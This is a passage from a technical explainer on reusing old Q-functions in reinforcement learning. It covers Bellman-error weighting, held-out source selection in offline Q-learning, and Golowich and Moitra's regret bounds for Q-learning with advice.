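| The seven without reward | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight | 0.055 | 0.125 | 0.69 |

Until the agent reaches the reward, it gives no weight to an old Q-function that would lead it straight there. A single rewarded step then raises the weight to 0.69. The check therefore fails in tasks where the first reward is hard to find, which is where the old values could help most.

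The theory excludes this case by assuming that an episode can start from any state with any first action. In the corridor, some episodes would then start with a right move from state 4, so the agent would receive the reward without having to find its way there. A critic that outputs zero would have an error on those steps. The constant C reflects how much the proof depends on this assumption, and the bound grows without limit as the probability of the least likely start approaches zero. A robot that starts every attempt from the same position violates the assumption.

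The experiments don't isolate this problem. HalfCheetah and Ant reward speed at every step, so a critic that outputs zero is wrong from the beginning. A suitable test would use a task with one distant reward and record α before and after the agent first reaches it. An engineer could keep α fixed until then, but a misleading old Q-function might prevent the agent from ever reaching the reward.

The learned mappings can also produce a low error when the old Q-function doesn't help the agent. Suppose they send every state and action to the same entry in the old Q-function, with a value of q. As long as all rewards are zero, the error is only (1 − γ)q, or 1% of q with γ = 0.99. But every action then gets the same value, so the agent learns nothing from the old Q-function.

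Rewards help rule out bad mappings. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which one route to the goal passes a treasure. A method that matches only the movements in the two tasks can't distinguish a mapping onto that route from a mapping onto one without treasure. The Bellman loss, which includes rewards, is 0 for the right mapping and 1 for the wrong one.

Even when rewards are common, the size of the Bellman error is a poor measure of how much an old estimate harms the agent. The agent described earlier keeps pushing a locked door because its old values predict a reward behind it. The old Q-value of pushing is 1, but the true value is 0 if the agent never stops. Pushing leaves the agent in the same state, where it will push again, so with γ = 0.9 the Bellman error is 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 10 to every old value also produces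 an error of 0.1 but doesn't change any decision.

Random outcomes also add to the measured error, even when the critic is perfect. In the corridor where half of all moves fail, state 3 is worth 0.74 and state 4 is worth 0.91. After a right move from state 3, the reward plus the discounted next value is 0.82 if the move succeeds and 0.67 if it fails. The exact value of the move is halfway between, so a perfect critic has a measured error of about 0.07 on every such step, while a critic that outputs zero has none. Chen and colleagues found that transfer still sped up learning when they added noise to Ant's rewards and actions, so moderate noise doesn't necessarily prevent the method from working.

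### Testing a source on held-out data

An agent can also judge an old task by whether its data improves predictions in the new one. Wenxing Guo tested a selection rule of this kind in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*. The agent had only fixed recordings, so it couldn't correct a bad choice by exploring. Pooling all the sources instead did material harm in more than half of the runs.

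The simulation had one target task and five source tasks. Two sources were very similar to the target, one was somewhat similar, and two were designed to mislead. The learner had recordings from all five, not finished Q-networks. It modeled the Q-functions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty.

For each source, the program hides a third of the target data, predicts it with and without the source, and repeats this for each of the other thirds. It keeps the source if the predictions improve enough to outweigh a penalty for differences between the states and actions covered by the source and target data. It then tests whether using all the kept sources together improves on using the target data alone, and drops them all if it doesn't.

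The table shows how many runs, out of 30, produced a policy materially worse than one learned from the target data alone. Guo counted a policy as materially worse if the average true Q-value of its chosen actions was more than 0.010 lower. The last column shows the average change in that value with selected sources.

| Steps per task | Worse with all sources | Worse with selected sources | Squared Q error, target data alone | Squared Q error, selected sources | Change in policy |
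|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 3 | 0.055 | 0.046 | +0.019 |
| 50 | 20 | 8 | 0.044 | 0.034 | −0.009 |
| 80 | 21 | 8 | 0.030 | 0.024 | −0.020 |
| 120 | 17 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.013 | −0.002 |
| 170 | 8 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.007 | +0.002 |

Selection reduced the harm at every sample size. With little data, it often did so by not transferring anything. At 30 steps, the program used only the target data in 10 of the 30 runs. At 120 steps or more, it always used at least one source.

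Misleading sources don't account for all the remaining harm. At 80 steps, the program kept a misleading source in only two runs, but eight policies were materially worse. Also at 80 steps, the selected sources lowered the average Q error by 20%, but the average policy got worse.

The Q error counts all four actions equally, but the policy depends on which action has the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are worth 0.13 and 0.10. Estimates of 0.43 and 0.40 have a squared error of 0.09 but lead to the right choice, while estimates of 0.10 and 0.13 have a squared error of only 0.0009 and lead to the wrong one. In Guo's target task, the three best actions had baseline values of 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07, and the typical error was still about 0.15 at 80 steps. Errors of that size can easily reverse the order of the actions, so a modest reduction in the average error doesn't ensure better decisions.

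The policy also depends on uncertainty, because it subtracts 0.75 standard deviations from each action's estimate and chooses the action with the highest result. This penalty matters most for the fourth action, which is usually the worst and makes up only 3% of the target data. At 80 steps with selected sources, the policy chose that action in 13% of test states, compared with 29% without the penalty. Adding source data reduces the model's uncertainty, which shrinks the penalty and may leave the policy less protected against a wrong estimate.

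The selection rule shares a limitation with QAvatar. The held-out data consists of Bellman targets, which contain the program's own estimates of later values, so a source can score well by matching estimates that are wrong.

Guo also tried the method on records of 156 people choosing between cards whose chances of paying off changed over time. For each person, the program could draw on the records of seven others. When it considered only immediate payoffs, its choices had an expected payoff of 0.0122 with selected sources and 0.0086 with the same number of randomly chosen ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. Learning from the person's own record alone did worst. The differences are small, and Guo added the comparison with random sources after examining the evaluation data.

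### Using advice without trusting it

The agent may not be able to tell whether old values are good until it has acted on them, which loses reward if they are bad. In *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, Golowich and Moitra (2021) therefore look for an algorithm that benefits from good predictions but still learns when they are bad. Their agent starts with a predicted optimal Q-value for every state and action. These predictions might come from a simulator or an earlier task.

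Golowich and Moitra say good predictions must have a property they call distillation. In every state, the predicted value of the best action must be at least as high as its true value. A relaxed version allows small underestimates, or a nearly optimal action in place of the best one. Predictions for other actions may be wrong, but they do harm if they exceed the best action's true value. Golowich and Moitra call the set of state-action pairs with such overestimates the fooling set. It also includes the best action if its predicted value is too high.

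The guarantees limit the agent's regret, which here means its total shortfall over T steps. N is the number of state-action pairs, F is the size of the fooling set, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The table leaves out constants and factors that depend on the length of an episode.

| Predictions | Limit on regret | With N = 10,000, F = 100 and λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | √(NT) | 100√T |
| Good | √(λNT) + √(FT) | 20√T |
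| Arbitrary | √(NT/λ) | 1,000√T |

In this example, good predictions reduce the limit to a fifth and bad ones raise it tenfold. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious, so it gains less from good predictions and loses less to bad ones. Even with bad predictions, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T grows.

In the single-state version of the algorithm, the agent explores for the first λT steps without relying on the predictions. It keeps a range of plausible values for each action, which narrows with experience. Afterwards, it moves any prediction outside its action's range to the nearest end and takes the action with the highest resulting value. If an action has a prediction of 0.9 but its observed rewards suggest a value between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent uses 0.6.

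The early exploration protects the agent when the prediction for the best action is too low. Without it, the agent could settle on the second-best action, whose prediction is correct, and never discover the mistake. With many states, errors also spread between states through bootstrapping. The full algorithm therefore uses a more elaborate correction rule and lets each state leave the exploration phase separately.

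Golowich and Moitra use another one-state example to show why accurate predictions aren't enough. Suppose there are 100 actions, the best is worth 1, and the others are worth 0.995. A prediction of 0.995 for every action is wrong only for the best one, and only by 0.005, but the agent can't tell from it which action is best, so it still has to try them all. If the predictions are exact except for one inferior action, whose prediction may be wrong by any amount, the limit on regret is about 100 times lower.

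The theory requires more of old values than many practical uses do. If all the rewards double, the old Q-function still ranks every action correctly, but it fails the condition because it underestimates the best action's value. An old Q-function from an easier task usually meets the condition because its values are too high for the new task. MaxQInit also relies on old values being too high rather than too low, but its guarantee requires high enough values for every action, not just the best one.

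Meeting the condition doesn't ensure a large saving in exploration. In the corridor where half of all moves start to fail, the old Q-values are high enough for the best action in every state. But six of the eight state-action pairs belong to the fooling set, because their old values exceed the most the agent can now earn from that state. The old Q-function therefore saves little by this measure, even though an agent that always took the action with the highest old value would act optimally.
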